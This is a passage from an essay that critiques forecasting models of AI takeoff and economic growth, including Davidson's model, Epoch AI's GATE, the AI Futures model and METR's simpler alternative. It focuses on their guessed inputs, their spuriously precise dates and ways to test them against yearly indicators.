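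These dates are only as reliable as the guess of 10³², which nobody can check yet. Davidson also doubted that 10²⁷ effective FLOP would be enough for AI to do a fifth of cognitive tasks, and he seems to have been right. The largest training runs have now passed that level, and national statistics show nothing like the $10 trillion a year that he thought such AI could add to world output. This evidence is weak because his definition only requires that firms could put AI to work within a year if they made it a priority, and many firms are slow to adopt it.

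GATE's premium for building chips quickly looks too high. Under its default inputs, spending $200 billion in a year would roughly double the world's stock of AI compute, but in 2025 buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips and the stock tripled. GATE's investment figure of $25 trillion is harder to test, because it is what an all-knowing planner would have spent. Epoch AI interprets the gap between this figure and actual spending as a sign that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that investors have good reasons for caution that the model leaves out, such as competition that would stop them from keeping the profits.

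The AI Futures model is too new to test fairly. Within a year, the modellers pushed back its predecessor's forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years.

### Precise dates from guessed inputs

A date such as 2043 can seem more certain than the guesses behind it, and few people who hear the date will see those guesses. Davidson calls his choice of 20 per cent as the start of takeoff "fairly arbitrary". He estimates that unlimited AI without extra equipment would raise output sixfold, but calls this a "wild guess". GATE's estimate of the compute needed to replace a worker at the easiest tasks comes from a 1994 program that recognised handwritten digits.

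A more detailed model isn't necessarily better. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. METR warns that such a complicated model can be hard to understand and can fit the past too closely, though it could also be more accurate. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. It is much easier to check, but it leaves out many factors that could make that date wrong.

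The modellers can reasonably reply that forecasts made without a model also rest on guesses, which are harder to see. Davidson published ranges for his inputs, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers enter their own. Davidson also corrected his results by hand for what the simulation left out. He kept the median takeoff at about three years but widened the range, with a 10 per cent chance of a takeoff shorter than four months and a 10 per cent chance of one longer than 20 years.

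In the documentation for GATE, Epoch AI recommends the model for finding general patterns and warns that its exact numbers are much less reliable. Some may be errors, because the program that searches for the planner's best choices can fail. Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

Critics also say that GATE leaves out too many obstacles to growth. Epoch AI accepts that the model must miss some, but answers that modellers who keep adding obstacles until the results look normal are choosing their conclusion in advance. That is a good argument against adding obstacles without evidence, but it doesn't justify leaving out known ones, such as the need for robots. GATE's most startling results depend on leaving those out.

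The independent checks that Sarma and colleagues call for could begin before full automation, because each model also implies yearly values for chip prices, spending, algorithmic progress or the length of tasks AI can complete. An error in any of these would show up years before the predicted date of full automation.
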